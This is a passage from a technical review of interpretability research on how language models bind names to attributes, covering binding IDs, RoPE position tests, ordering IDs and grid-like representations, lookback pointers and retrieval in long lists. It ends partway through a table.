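Because RoPE rotates only queries and keys, the saved activation x_n of the token at position n contains no rotation. When a token in the question attends to it, each attention layer computes the rotated key R_n W_k x_n. Feng and Steinhardt replaced R_n in every layer with R_n*, the rotation for a different position n*. The question's tokens then attend to the same activation as if it were at position n*. This would not work in GPT-2, whose saved activations contain their original positions.

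The model processes the context, and the researchers save the activations of every context token at every layer. They then assign new position numbers to two of the saved activations. Next, the model processes the question, which stays at its usual position, while attending to the saved context. Finally, the researchers record the log-probability of each candidate answer.

The researchers moved the two activations toward and then past each other, each by one position per step. If each word and full stop is one token, "Alice" is token 0 and "Bob" is token 9, so after x steps they are at positions x and 9 − x. At x = 4 they are at 4 and 5, at x = 5 they have just passed each other, and at x = 9 they have swapped positions. In a separate run, the researchers did the same with the countries, which are also nine tokens apart. All other tokens kept their positions, so when "Alice" is at position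 4, it shares that position with "capital". Ordinary text could not put two tokens at the same position, but each attention score is still well defined.

The model can fail this test, whereas it could not fail one that shifted the whole prompt by a constant. If the model linked each person to the nearest country after the name, swapping the countries' apparent positions would reverse both answers, with a confused region around the midpoint. If it used only the binding IDs, nothing would change at any step. If it used both, the result would fall between these two, with a smaller difference between the right and wrong answers.

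The table shows what four possible mechanisms predict in the two tests, using the food example. The question is always what Ann likes.

| How the model might link Ann to tea | "Tea" replaced by the first food of another prompt | Apparent positions of "tea" and "jam" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The activation at "tea" contains Ann's name | No clear answer | Tea |
| The model looks for a food at a certain apparent position | New food | Jam |
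| Shared label, chosen afresh for each prompt | No clear answer | Tea |
| Shared label, fixed by the pair's place in the list | New food | Tea |

LLaMA-30b's behavior matched the last row. Fully swapping the positions of the two names hardly changed the mean log-probabilities. After a swap of the two countries, the correct answers still had higher log-probabilities, but the values had drifted slightly as the countries moved. A country became more likely as an answer when it moved to a later position and less likely when it moved to an earlier one, whichever person the question named.

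### Is the drift only a bias?

Feng and Steinhardt call this drift a position-dependent bias and argue that it isn't evidence against position independence. They give two reasons.

One explanation is that RoPE itself may favour later tokens. They cite the claim by Su and colleagues that attention under RoPE decays with distance, which would favour the country closer to the question if the model has to choose between two at some stage. But RoPE need not produce such a decay. Barbero and colleagues point out that the usual argument for decay starts with a query and a key that point in the same direction, so rotating one against the other reduces their dot product. If they start out misaligned, a rotation can increase it. For queries and keys drawn at random from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

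*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives the decay argument more support, for attention that relies on RoPE's slowly rotating coordinates. With d for the distance between two tokens and θ for the rotation speed, it proves that the attention weight lies between two multiples of terms of the form

`e^(−c d² θ²)`

with a different constant c in each bound. It describes this decay as much weaker than the decay that some other position encodings build in directly. Over several layers, a second factor grows with distance, because information from an early token can reach a late one by more routes through the tokens in between. Feng and Steinhardt's intervention leaves this second factor alone, since it changes only the rotations. If the theory applies to LLaMA, it predicts the direction of their drift, but not its size. It also implies that moving a fact later in real text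 could have a different effect, because there both factors would change.

In their experiment, the drift must come from the rotations, because nothing else changed. But it need not be an automatic consequence of RoPE, since training may have taught some heads to favour nearby answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found a similar preference in GPT-3, which uses learned absolute position embeddings. After three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 rated nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

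Their other reason is that a simple correction removes the drift without using the right answers. The table shows invented numbers for our example, with a much larger drift than they observed. The entries are log-probabilities, except in the last two rows, which show log-probabilities minus a baseline.

| | Tea | Jam | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions, question about Ann | −2 | −4 | Tea |
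| Original positions, question about Bob | −4 | −2 | Jam |
| Foods swapped, question about Ann | −0.5 | −5.5 | Tea |
| Foods swapped, question about Bob | −2.5 | −3.5 | Tea (wrong) |
| Swapped and calibrated, question about Ann | +1 | −1 | Tea |
| Swapped and calibrated, question about Bob | −1 | +1 | Jam |

The swap added 1.5 to tea and subtracted 1.5 from jam, whichever person the question names. To calibrate, we take the median for each food over both questions, which is −1.5 for tea and −4.5 for jam. Subtracting these medians makes both answers correct again. In the real experiment, the median is taken over all 100 contexts and both questions, with one median for whichever country comes first and another for whichever comes second. The calibration therefore corrects for an attribute's place in the list, not for how common a particular country is.

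This procedure can't restore a binding the model has lost. If the swap had also reversed the link, the log-probabilities would be −2.5 and −3.5 for Ann, and −0.5 and −5.5 for Bob. The medians would be the same as before, and both calibrated answers would be wrong.

We can measure the binding separately from the bias with the contrast

`B = [s(Ann, tea) − s(Ann, jam)] − [s(Bob, tea) − s(Bob, jam)]`

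where s(Ann, tea) is the log-probability of "tea" when the question is about Ann. Adding a constant to both tea entries, or to both jam entries, leaves B unchanged. In the table, B is 4 before the swap and 4 after it. If position carried the whole binding, the swap would change it to −4.

Calibrated accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can hide a large loss of strength. If tea had log-probabilities of −1.49 for Ann and −1.51 for Bob, and jam had −4.51 and −4.49, calibrated accuracy would still be perfect, although B would have fallen from 4 to 0.04. This is not a serious worry for the position test, because Feng and Steinhardt plotted the mean log-probabilities, where such a drop would be obvious.

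They credit median calibration to Zhao and colleagues, whose main method instead gets its baseline from a meaningless input such as "N/A". It puts this input in place of the review to be rated, records the probability of each label, and divides later probabilities by these values. Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting log-probabilities, so the arithmetic is similar. The "N/A" baseline needs no other test questions, whereas the median needs answers to questions about both people.

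I think "bias" is a fair name for the drift if the question is whether position stores the binding, because an effect that is the same for both questions gives the model no information about who likes what. But the drift still affects users, who ask one question and get the uncalibrated answer. A strong enough preference for later facts would make that answer wrong.

Feng and Steinhardt also propose giving all the attributes the same apparent position, so that the model could not use differences in position or be biased by them. This could have been a cleaner test than the swap, but they mention it only as a way to limit the bias and report no results for it.

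### Changing the labels directly

The position test shows what doesn't carry the binding. To find what does, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that each activation is a sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the ID:

`Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)`, and `Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)`

We can't observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) separately, but we can estimate their difference. The researchers averaged the difference between second-country and first-country activations over 500 samples, so that the effects of particular countries largely cancelled out. They added this average to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the assumption is right, this swaps the two IDs without changing how the words themselves are represented. They did the same for names.

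The table gives the calibrated accuracy, counting an answer as right if it fits the original text.

| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping the labels on one side made the model swap the two answers almost every time. Swapping them on both sides restored the original answers, since the labels matched again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model matches part of the name's activation with part of the country's activation, and that these parts can be changed without changing the words.

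But the average difference contains everything that consistently distinguishes second countries from first ones. The second country is second in order of mention, is nine tokens further into the prompt, and can attend to a complete earlier fact. The vector could encode any of these differences.

In a transfer experiment, the researchers took contexts with three pairs from the capitals task and removed the differences between the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added difference vectors estimated from the same task or from others. Vectors from the capitals task itself brought accuracy to 0.88, and vectors from a parallel version, such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", brought it to 0.87. Vectors from a task about people's favourite foods gave 0.80, and vectors from one about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Random vectors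 gave 0.31.

In the parallel sentence, the names are two tokens apart instead of nine, but their order is the same, so the labels probably don't encode an exact number of tokens. This evidence is weak, because the name and country vectors came from the same sentences and might have matched whatever scale the labels used. In later experiments that varied order and token index separately, the labels tracked order of mention.

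The labels also seem to vary continuously. In LLaMA-13b, combinations of the difference vectors still worked as labels, even when they extended beyond the original vectors. When the labels of two pairs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. A model could therefore confuse neighbouring facts in a long list even if each fact had a working label.

### Other tasks, and an exception

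The label swaps had the expected effect in most of the tasks tested, and worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families.

They also repeated the position test on other tasks, though only with small shifts around the original and the fully swapped arrangements. In the most demanding task, LLaMA-65b read which country each of two people lives in, followed by statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan." To say which colour one of the people likes, it had to go from the person to the country, then to the capital, and then to the colour. They report that factorizability and position independence both held. Swapping the labels on one side reduced accuracy from 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping them on both sides brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77. The model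 evidently used the altered bindings in multi-step reasoning as well as in simple lookup.

Multiple choice was an exception. In this task, the prompt lists two answer options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review, and the model must give the letter matching the review's sentiment. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this, so the researchers used Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied activations from the end of each of its option lines into the first.

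Copying the activations at only the last part of "Negative" and the whitespace after it changed almost all the answers. Under the binding ID hypothesis, this should have changed nothing, because both prompts have "Negative" first and "Positive" second, so the words and IDs at those tokens are the same. The activations must therefore also contain the letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

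A model with direct binding doesn't need a label that records order. It could store "A goes with Positive" in one place and find it wherever that place is. We might expect such a binding to survive a move especially well, but the paper reports no position test for this task.

### Do the two properties imply binding IDs?

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that any model with both factorizability and position independence must use binding IDs.

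Γ_A(jam, 0) is the activation at "jam" from a prompt in which jam belongs to the first pair, and Γ_A(tea, 1) is the activation at "tea" from a prompt in which tea belongs to the second pair. If we put these activations in the first and second food positions of our prompt, then by factorizability the model links Ann to jam and Bob to tea. If we then swap the apparent positions of the two foods, tea appears in Ann's sentence and jam in Bob's, just as in the original text. But by position independence the swap changes nothing, so the model still links Ann to jam. The link therefore depends on the 0 or 1 that came with each activation, not on where the activation appears to be. This property defines the binding ID mechanism.

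The argument works if the two properties hold exactly and the interventions can be combined. The experiments show only that the properties hold approximately and on average, and the researchers mostly tested them separately. The label swaps provide evidence that doesn't rely on this argument, because they change the labels directly.

My main reservation is about what the conclusion means, because k starts out as the pair's place in the list in the prompt that supplied the activation, and nothing later in the argument removes that meaning. A model that marked Ann and tea with "first", and Bob and jam with "second", would pass both tests and satisfy the definition. So would a model that stored rough token indices in its activations, if it could match a name's index with its attribute's index. Moving an activation changed its rotation but preserved any position information stored inside it.

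If we rewrite the prompt with Bob's sentence first, these labels should change from 0 to 1 for both Ann and tea, like the ordering IDs described earlier. Position independence in Feng and Steinhardt's sense therefore concerns how the model uses a binding it has already stored. It doesn't imply that the model would store the same labels if the fact appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

### How far the result reaches

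The researchers kept the saved context fixed while the model processed the question, so moving a fact could not change the stored activations of later facts. Moving a sentence in a real prompt would make the model recompute the activations for that fact and every fact after it. This recomputation could introduce errors even if the model reads stored bindings perfectly.

The moves were also short. At RoPE's standard speeds, half of the coordinate pairs turn by less than 0.01 radians per token, so a move of nine tokens turns them by less than 0.09 radians, or about five degrees. The test could still detect a model that told the two countries apart by their apparent positions, because such a model would need coordinates fast enough to distinguish positions nine tokens apart, and the swap would have reversed its answers. But a nine-token move would hardly affect heads that compare labels using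 slow coordinates. A move of five hundred tokens might affect them, since it turns a coordinate pair with a speed of 0.01 radians per token by 5 radians.

Finally, the position test used only two facts, so even a crude label would be enough to tell them apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that earlier work on short lists found strong evidence for retrieval by position in the context, but that this mechanism becomes unreliable for facts in the middle as the list grows. Here "position" means order of mention, so their finding is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's. But it suggests that labels that work for two facts may not work for twenty.

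### The same test with images

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, repeated the position test in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images and text. Each image shows two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text reads "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The question is what the sphere contains. To answer, the model has to link the sphere to the phrase "green object" and that phrase to the letter P.

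The researchers slid the activations of the two objects past each other, then did the same with the colour words and with the items. The activations of the text tokens moved by less than ten positions, as in the original experiment. The objects' activations moved by up to 120 positions, with the full swap at about 100, because an image takes up many tokens. In every case, the correct item stayed more likely than the other one. This extends the result to images and, for the objects in the image, to moves about ten times as long.

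The label swaps also worked. Swapping the objects' labels reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 for one object and 0.05 for the other, and swapping both the objects' and the items' labels restored it to 1.00 and 0.95. Swapping the colour words' labels had no effect, although the colours connect the image to the text. The model seems to have linked each object to its item by the time the question arrives, and to no longer need the colour.

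Saravanan and colleagues also replaced the objects with ones from another image. The new objects' colours no longer matched the text, but the model still gave them the old objects' items. From their published log-probabilities, I calculate a contrast B of 8.8 for the original objects and 8.0 for the replacements, so most of the binding survived.

Some details make this study less conclusive than it looks. The mean log-probability of the right item was only about −9, or roughly one in ten thousand, so although the model ranked it above the other candidates, it would usually have written something else first. The researchers' interventions on an object also included three tokens on every side, a margin they chose because it gave the best results. The objects always stood at the same locations in the image, so the labels could simply record those locations.

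## Separating order of mention from token index: the ordering ID experiments

In Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, the second fact always came nine tokens after the first, so a label meaning "second" would have behaved the same as a label meaning "nine tokens further on". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, wrote prompts that separate the two. They argue that the label is an ordering ID, which marks whether an entity or attribute came first, second or third.

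### A direction along which order increases

The ordering ID experiments use prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They record Llama2-7B's activation at the box's letter in this last sentence, over 1,000 samples. The letter gives no information about order, since Box E comes sixth in one prompt and fifth in another. Any information about order at this token must therefore have come through attention to the list.

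To look for such a trace, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With the activations as the rows of a matrix M, it computes

`M = U Σ V^T`

where the columns of V are the directions, starting with the one that accounts for the most variation. They kept the first two. PCA receives no information about the order of the boxes. Even so, in the middle layers, and most clearly in layer 8 of 32, the activations lined up along one direction, from first boxes at one end to seventh boxes at the other. In the other layers they were tangled together.

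Unlike PCA, partial least squares (PLS) regression is given the order and finds directions in the activations that vary with it. The first PLS direction and the first PCA direction each predicted order almost perfectly.

### Steps from coffee to stone to map

A direction may track order without the model using it, so Dai and colleagues edited the activation x at the letter of the first box:

`x* = x + α B^T (B x + β v)`

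The two rows of B are the PCA directions, so Bx gives the activation's coordinates along them, and B^T maps coordinates back to activation space. The step v has size 2.5 along the order direction, β is the number of steps, and α, set to 3, scales the whole edit. The second coordinate stays at a fixed value.

In the prompt about coffee in Box Z, the question was always what Box Z contains. The answers changed as follows.

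| Steps | No edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places down the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

One answer is off. The third step still gives "map", and the fourth skips to "string". Dai and colleagues explain that each order occupies a range of values along the direction. A step of fixed size can therefore stay within a range or jump over the next one.

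The averages followed the same pattern in all six versions of the task, which included objects that people sell, move or push. As the number of steps grew, the model's score for each object rose, peaked at roughly the matching step, and then fell. The method also worked in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama fine-tuned on code, after the researchers chose new settings for each model.

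The formula does slightly more than take steps. If the rows of B are orthonormal, applying B to both sides gives

`B x* = (1 + α) B x + α β v`

so the edit also multiplies the existing coordinates by four, even when β is zero. A second experiment avoids this. It replaces the hand-chosen step with the average difference, within the two-dimensional subspace, between activations for later boxes and activations for first boxes:

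`x* = x + α B^T s`, where `s = mean(B x_k − B x_0)`

Here x_0 belongs to a first box and x_k to the box k places later. Adding the difference for k = 3 raised the score of the object three places down the list, and the model gave that object as its answer more often. The results resembled those of the first edit, so the multiplication probably did not cause them.

### Three datasets against the token index

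"The coffee is in Box Z," takes seven tokens if each word and comma counts as one, so the box letters in the standard prompt have indices 5, 12, 19 and so on. Because the index rises by seven with each box, a direction that stored token index would look exactly like one that stored order. Dai and colleagues built three datasets to test whether the direction stores token index instead of order.

| Change to the prompt | Token index | Token distance to the question | Order of mention | Test | Result |
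|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one sentence before the target fact | Same for all targets | Same for all targets | Differs | Plot of activations | Targets still spread out by order |
| Filler words in front | Rises for every fact | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rank correlation | Near zero with filler length, high with order |
| "ah, ah, ..." after the first fact | Rises for every fact but the first | Rises for the first fact only | Unchanged | Steps along the direction | Answers move down the list as before |

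#### Repeated sentences

For the first dataset, they filled part of the prompt with copies of a fixed sentence, which they call a pseudo-relation. With room for three facts, two of the prompts might be:

- "The PC is in Box Z, the PC is in Box Z, the cup is in Box K. Box K contains the"
- "The PC is in Box Z, the cup is in Box K, the lamp is in Box R. Box R contains the"

The box in the question has token index 19 in both prompts, but Box K is the second distinct box mentioned in its prompt, while Box R is the third. When the researchers applied PCA to activations from such prompts, they again found a clear direction along which order of mention increased.

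Because the target fact always comes last, its distance from the question is also the same in every prompt. The dataset therefore controls for token distance too, although Dai and colleagues present it only as a control for index. The dataset also helps show how the model counts, because if the model counted every sentence, including repeats, both targets would be third and there would be no order to find.

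The weakness is that, in a prompt of fixed length, a target later in the order has fewer copies before it. PCA finds whatever varies most, so the direction in these prompts could partly reflect the amount of repetition. The evidence is also a plot rather than an intervention, so it can't support the claim that the direction does not causally depend on token index.

#### Filler in front

In the second dataset, filler phrases of different lengths, such as "OK" or "There is no particular reason", precede the list. The activations' ranking by their coordinate on the order direction had almost zero correlation with filler length and a high correlation with order of mention.

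This is weaker evidence than it seems. All the models studied use RoPE, and filler placed before the list shifts the list and the question by the same amount. As explained earlier, the shift itself doesn't change a RoPE model's activations, though the presence of the filler text can. A label that stored the distance to the question, or the number of tokens since the list began, would also have shown no correlation with filler length.

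The size of the shifts also matters. Suppose the direction stored only token index, and the fillers were one to five tokens long. Across all seven boxes, the rank correlation would be 0.99 with order but only 0.14 with filler length, because moving one place down the list adds more tokens than any of the fillers. A pure index code would therefore come close to the reported pattern. A much better test would compare only prompts that ask about the same place in the list, because a pure index code would then have a correlation of 1 with filler length.

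#### Interjections after the first fact

Only the third of the three datasets tests the rival hypothesis with an intervention. After the first fact, the researchers inserted so many interjections ("ah, ah, ...") that the last one had a higher token index than anything in the original list. Then they took steps from the first box as before.

With the interjections added, the answers moved down the list much as they had without them. If each step added seven tokens to a stored index, one step would now point to an interjection, and nothing would favor the answer "stone". If the model instead gave the object nearest to the stored index, the first few steps would still produce "coffee", because the second fact is now so far away. Later steps might reach "stone", but six steps would add only 42 tokens, too few to reach the map. The result is also evidence against a label that records the number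 of tokens since the first fact, which the filler test could not detect.

Token distance is harder to rule out, because the interjections leave the second to seventh facts as far from the question as before. A label that encodes exact distance should still fail, because a step from the first fact would again end among the interjections. But a coarse label, which marks the first fact only as "the most distant one", could pass. The repeated sentences hold distance constant, but the evidence from them is only a plot. Zhou later used filler to put order and token distance in conflict, and order had the stronger effect.

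### Order without binding

If the label links a box to its object, both should have it. Dai and colleagues checked this by also measuring activations at objects, in prompts that end with phrases like "The coffee is in". An object's coordinate on the order direction was usually closer to its own box's coordinate than to other boxes' coordinates. A simple threshold on the difference between an object's and a box's coordinates identified the true pairs better on this direction than on the second or third PCA direction.

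They then rewrote the prompts so that objects and boxes appeared in the same order but were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The coordinates of objects and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than before. The model therefore seems to mark order whether or not the text states a relation.

So binding can't consist only of matching labels. A model that relied only on matching would output that the apple is in Box E, although the text puts it somewhere else. Dai and colleagues do not report what the model answers here. If it answers correctly, it must also use some record of whether the text relates the apple to Box E.

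### What position independence means if the label is an order

Feng and Steinhardt found that models use binding labels regardless of token position, while Dai and colleagues found that the labels record a position in the list. These findings are compatible because the model sets an ordering ID when it processes the list, and Feng and Steinhardt changed apparent token positions only after the model had written the labels.

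For our example, "Ann likes tea. Bob likes jam. What does Ann like?", order labels predict the following.

| Change | Apparent token position of "tea" | Label at "Ann" in the question | Label at "tea" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | First | First | Tea |
| Stored "tea" and "jam" trade apparent positions | 6 | First | First | Tea |
| Four filler tokens in front | 6 | First | First | Tea |
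| The two sentences swapped in the text | 6 | Second | Second | Tea |
| One step along the order direction at "Ann" in the question | 2 | Second | First | Jam |

Three of these changes put "tea" at token 6, but its label changes only when the sentences are swapped, which also changes Ann's. The last change alters only one of the two labels, so the answer becomes "jam".

The 2023 claim of position independence therefore means that once the model has written its labels, the binding survives a change of apparent token position. But the label itself comes from the fact's place in the sequence of facts. If we put "Cal likes figs." in front of the prompt, the labels for Ann and tea should both change from "first" to "second", even though their own sentence is unchanged. Filler of the same length should not change either label.

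The two papers examine different tokens, which leaves a gap in this account. Feng and Steinhardt changed labels at the names and countries in the context, while Dai and colleagues measured only activations in the question, which they list as a limitation. Their 2024 experiments do not test whether the question's token copies its label from the list, or at least holds something comparable with the labels there. This is a natural assumption, since the model has to match them.

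If the assumption is right, it helps rule out token distance. A token in the list can't attend to anything after it, so its activation can't contain its distance from a later question. It can contain a count of the tokens or facts from the start. A label in the question that matches the labels in the list would also have to be such a count, and the interjection test favours a count of facts.

### From a line to a grid

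One number per fact is enough when every box holds one object, but a single point on a line can't represent the separate places of three objects in the list. A short 2025 version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* also tested prompts in which the first box holds the first, third and sixth objects. For these prompts, PLS needed more than 20 components to predict the objects' orders well from the box's activation.

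Ordinary text also states different kinds of facts about each entity. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied short stories about three entities with up to four relations each. One story tells where a boot, a radio and a chair were each manufactured, designed, exported and banned. They propose that the model gives each attribute two numbers, one for the order in which its entity first appeared and one for the order in which its relation did. If the radio is the second product and "designed in" is the second relation, the country where the radio was designed has the address [2, 2].

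They wrote such descriptions for five domains, including cities, jobs and family relations, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them as stories, 1,000 per domain. They then used PLS to predict both numbers from the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the attribute tokens in the story. This also addresses a limitation of the 2024 work, because these tokens are in the context, not the question.

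Two to five components were enough for near-perfect predictions. As a control, Dai and colleagues also predicted randomly assigned numbers. The middle layers worked best, and they used layer 15 for most later tests. When they plotted the activations on the first two components, the attributes formed a rough grid, with one direction separating the entities and the other separating the relations. They call each place on the grid a cell.

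They also replaced the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 with unevenly increasing ones, such as 1, 3, 9, 27. PLS predicted these only slightly less well. They conclude that the activations preserve the order of the cells but not exact numbers. This doesn't quite follow. If the four relations were evenly spaced along a single line, a linear prediction of 1, 3, 9, 27 could explain at most 84% of the variance. A much better fit would mean the regression was using more than one dimension, in which case it might fit a scrambled sequence such as 1, 4, 2, 3 equally well. Testing a scrambled sequence would show whether increasing order matters.

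### Patching the grid

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues needed a question it could not answer by copying. A direct question such as "Jose is now living in?" nearly repeats the story's wording, so an induction head could find the answer. In this story, Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin. They instead asked "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which requires the model to work out the relation from the first pair and apply it to Jose.

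The researchers moved the activation of an attribute in the story, such as "Berlin", towards each of 10,000 points spread over the plane of the grid, and recorded the model's score for that attribute each time. The score was highest in the attribute's own cell and fell gradually towards the edges. In some domains, a few cells did not appear. Further analysis suggests that these cells overlap when only two dimensions are used.

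A control compared the grid with a random subspace. With W for the matrix that PLS learned and W_rand for a random one, the two edits were

`h* = h + α W^T (W h)` and `h* = h + α W_rand^T (W h)`

The first edit stretches the activation h along the grid's directions. The second adds the same coordinates along random directions. As α increased, accuracy fell steeply with the first edit and hardly changed with the second, so the damage depended on the directions used rather than on editing in general.

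Other edits changed one number at a time. Shifting the relation number at the example's attribute should make the model answer with a different relation for the same entity, and shifting the entity number at "Jose" should make it answer for another person. Both edits lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted answer, as did changing either number at the last token of the prompt. These results fit a mechanism in which the model takes the relation from the example and the entity from the question, and combines them at the last token into the address of a cell.

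### Transfer between domains

If the model used one grid for everything, a matrix W that PLS learned from stories about cities should read the grid in stories about jobs. Dai and colleagues found that this worked well for some pairs of domains and poorly for others. They therefore propose that the grid has a similar structure in each domain but a different location in activation space. To move activations from domain 2 to domain 1, they added a translation vector:

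`Δ = mean(h_1 − h_2)`, taken over attributes in the same cell

This correction improved predictions across domains. Translation vectors with random directions or lengths did worse, as did a learned matrix that maps one domain onto the other.

However, this definition gives each cell its own translation vector, so to choose the right vector we must already know which cell the attribute belongs to, which is what the prediction is supposed to tell us. Adding the vector also makes each cell's average equal to the average of the same cell in the other domain, which guarantees some improvement. Dai and colleagues recognise that the vectors may contain the answer. When they made predictions from the translation vectors alone, the results were sometimes better and sometimes worse than predictions from the uncorrected activations.

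A single vector for each pair of domains would avoid the problem. It would add the same constant to every prediction, so it could correct a shift of the whole grid but not supply information about individual cells. Until a test with such a vector succeeds, the transfer results are only weak evidence that domains share a grid.

### Is the grid semantic or merely positional?

The grid could still reflect where words appear in the story, because the first entity's attributes usually come before the second's, and the relations tend to follow the same order within each entity. Dai and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

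One test varied which relations had similar meanings. Each prompt linked a person to four jobs. The person held the first one, two or three, depending on the prompt, and disliked the rest. Attributes with similar relations formed blocks in the pattern of similarities, and the boundary between blocks moved to wherever the relation changed from holding to disliking. If the grid recorded only order, the pattern should have been the same in all three versions. A random projection of the same activations showed the blocks less clearly.

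The researchers conclude that the grid contains semantic information, so that similar relations get similar numbers. The results do seem to rule out a purely positional grid. But the change in meaning usually coincided with a word such as "yet" or "but", and similar relations were always next to each other, so the blocks could partly reflect how the text divides into clauses. Alternating the relations, so that the person held the first and third jobs and disliked the second and fourth, would distinguish the two explanations.

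Another test changed the order of the relations after the first entity. For example, the first person's sentence might give a birthplace and then a home, while a later person's sentence gives the home first. The later person's home mostly stayed in the second column of the grid, the column for homes. It would have moved to the first column if the relation number recorded only local word order. Matrices that PLS learned from the reordered stories predicted the numbers in the original stories with an R² (the share of variance explained) of around 0.8, and matrices learned from the original stories also worked on the reordered ones. This is lower than the near-perfect fit within one dataset, so word order may still have some influence. Editing the relation number changed the answers as before.

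The entity number passed a similar test. Some stories state where the window, the glass and the keyboard were made, then return to the window and state where it was designed. The country of design is the fourth attribute in the text but belongs to the first entity. PLS still predicted both numbers well, and matrices from the original stories remained largely accurate. A count of facts or tokens can't explain this, because the window's attributes are no longer next to each other. The model must connect the second mention of the window with the first and reuse its number.

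Zhou reports that activations at the end of the question follow the number of the fact instead. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The two results may describe different tokens. The prompts also differ, since Zhou's puts two entities in one fact, while the stories about the window spread several facts about one entity through the text. Nobody seems to have measured both tokens on the same prompts.

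The evidence for the grid is weaker in natural text. On Re-DocRED, a dataset of documents with labelled relations, Dai and colleagues could predict the two numbers better when a document resembled those in the training set. This might mean the model uses the grid in only some kinds of text, or that the grid's location varies so much between texts that a single linear probe can't find it.

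## Telling position from content in lists of twenty facts

The ordering ID experiments found marks of order in both the question and the list, but did not show how a model gets from one to the other. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) propose that models do this through a lookback mechanism, which retrieves facts by order of mention. This mechanism explains how models handle stories with two facts, but when Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of twenty, order alone no longer explained which fact a model retrieved.

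### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues studied how models track beliefs, using stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, which requires only the binding between Carla, the cup and the coffee.

According to their account, the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. It then makes two copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup. One copy, the *address*, goes to "coffee", the drink in the same sentence. The other, the *pointer*, goes to the last token of the prompt once the question has named Carla and the cup. Attention computes a query from the pointer and a key from the address, and the two match. The last token therefore attends to "coffee" and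 receives the *payload*, the information the model has stored alongside the address.

The model does this lookup twice. The first payload is the drink's ordering ID, "second", which the model then uses as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee". Using two lookups makes sense for a model that processes the story before the question. The story alone doesn't determine which fact will be needed, so the model labels all of them and later looks up the relevant one.

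To test the account, Prakash and colleagues patched activations in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 pairs of stories for each test. In one test, the second story has Carla fill the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle, and the question stays the same. They copied the last token's activation from this story into the run on the original. After layer 56, copying it made the model answer "tea" in every case, so by then the activation determined the word. Between layers 34 and 52, copying it made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer to the first drink explains this, because Carla's drink comes first in the second story and beer comes first in the original. If the activation had held only Carla's name, the answer would have stayed "coffee".

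Another test comes close to moving a fact by using a second story that states the same two facts in the opposite order, with Carla's sentence first. The researchers replaced the activations at "coffee" and "beer" in the original story with those the model computes for the same words in the second story. The words themselves stayed in place, but the model now answered "beer", most reliably when the researchers patched layers 33 to 38. The new activation at "coffee" carried the address "first", while the pointer from the question still pointed to "second". So moving a fact changes what the model stores about it.

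The answer normally stays the same because the pointer changes along with the address. Prakash and colleagues showed this by changing the IDs at the characters and containers, where the IDs originate. At layers 20 to 34, this switched the answer to "beer", but only when they froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, the change reached both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched.

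These tests establish the mechanism only for two facts. Like any swap, they also don't separate order of mention from token index or distance, so a label meaning "nearer the start" would give the same results as one meaning "first".

### Four facts and one patch

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which order and content lead to different answers. Their example has four facts.

| Place in the list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
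|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

At the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, they copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the original. This activation should contain whatever the model will use to find Ann's food, but not yet the food itself. There are three candidates for what the model uses, and each would now lead to a different food.

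| Mechanism | What the activation holds | What it finds in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of Ann's fact, second | The food in the second fact | jam |
| Lexical | The name in the question, Ann | The food in Ann's fact | ale |
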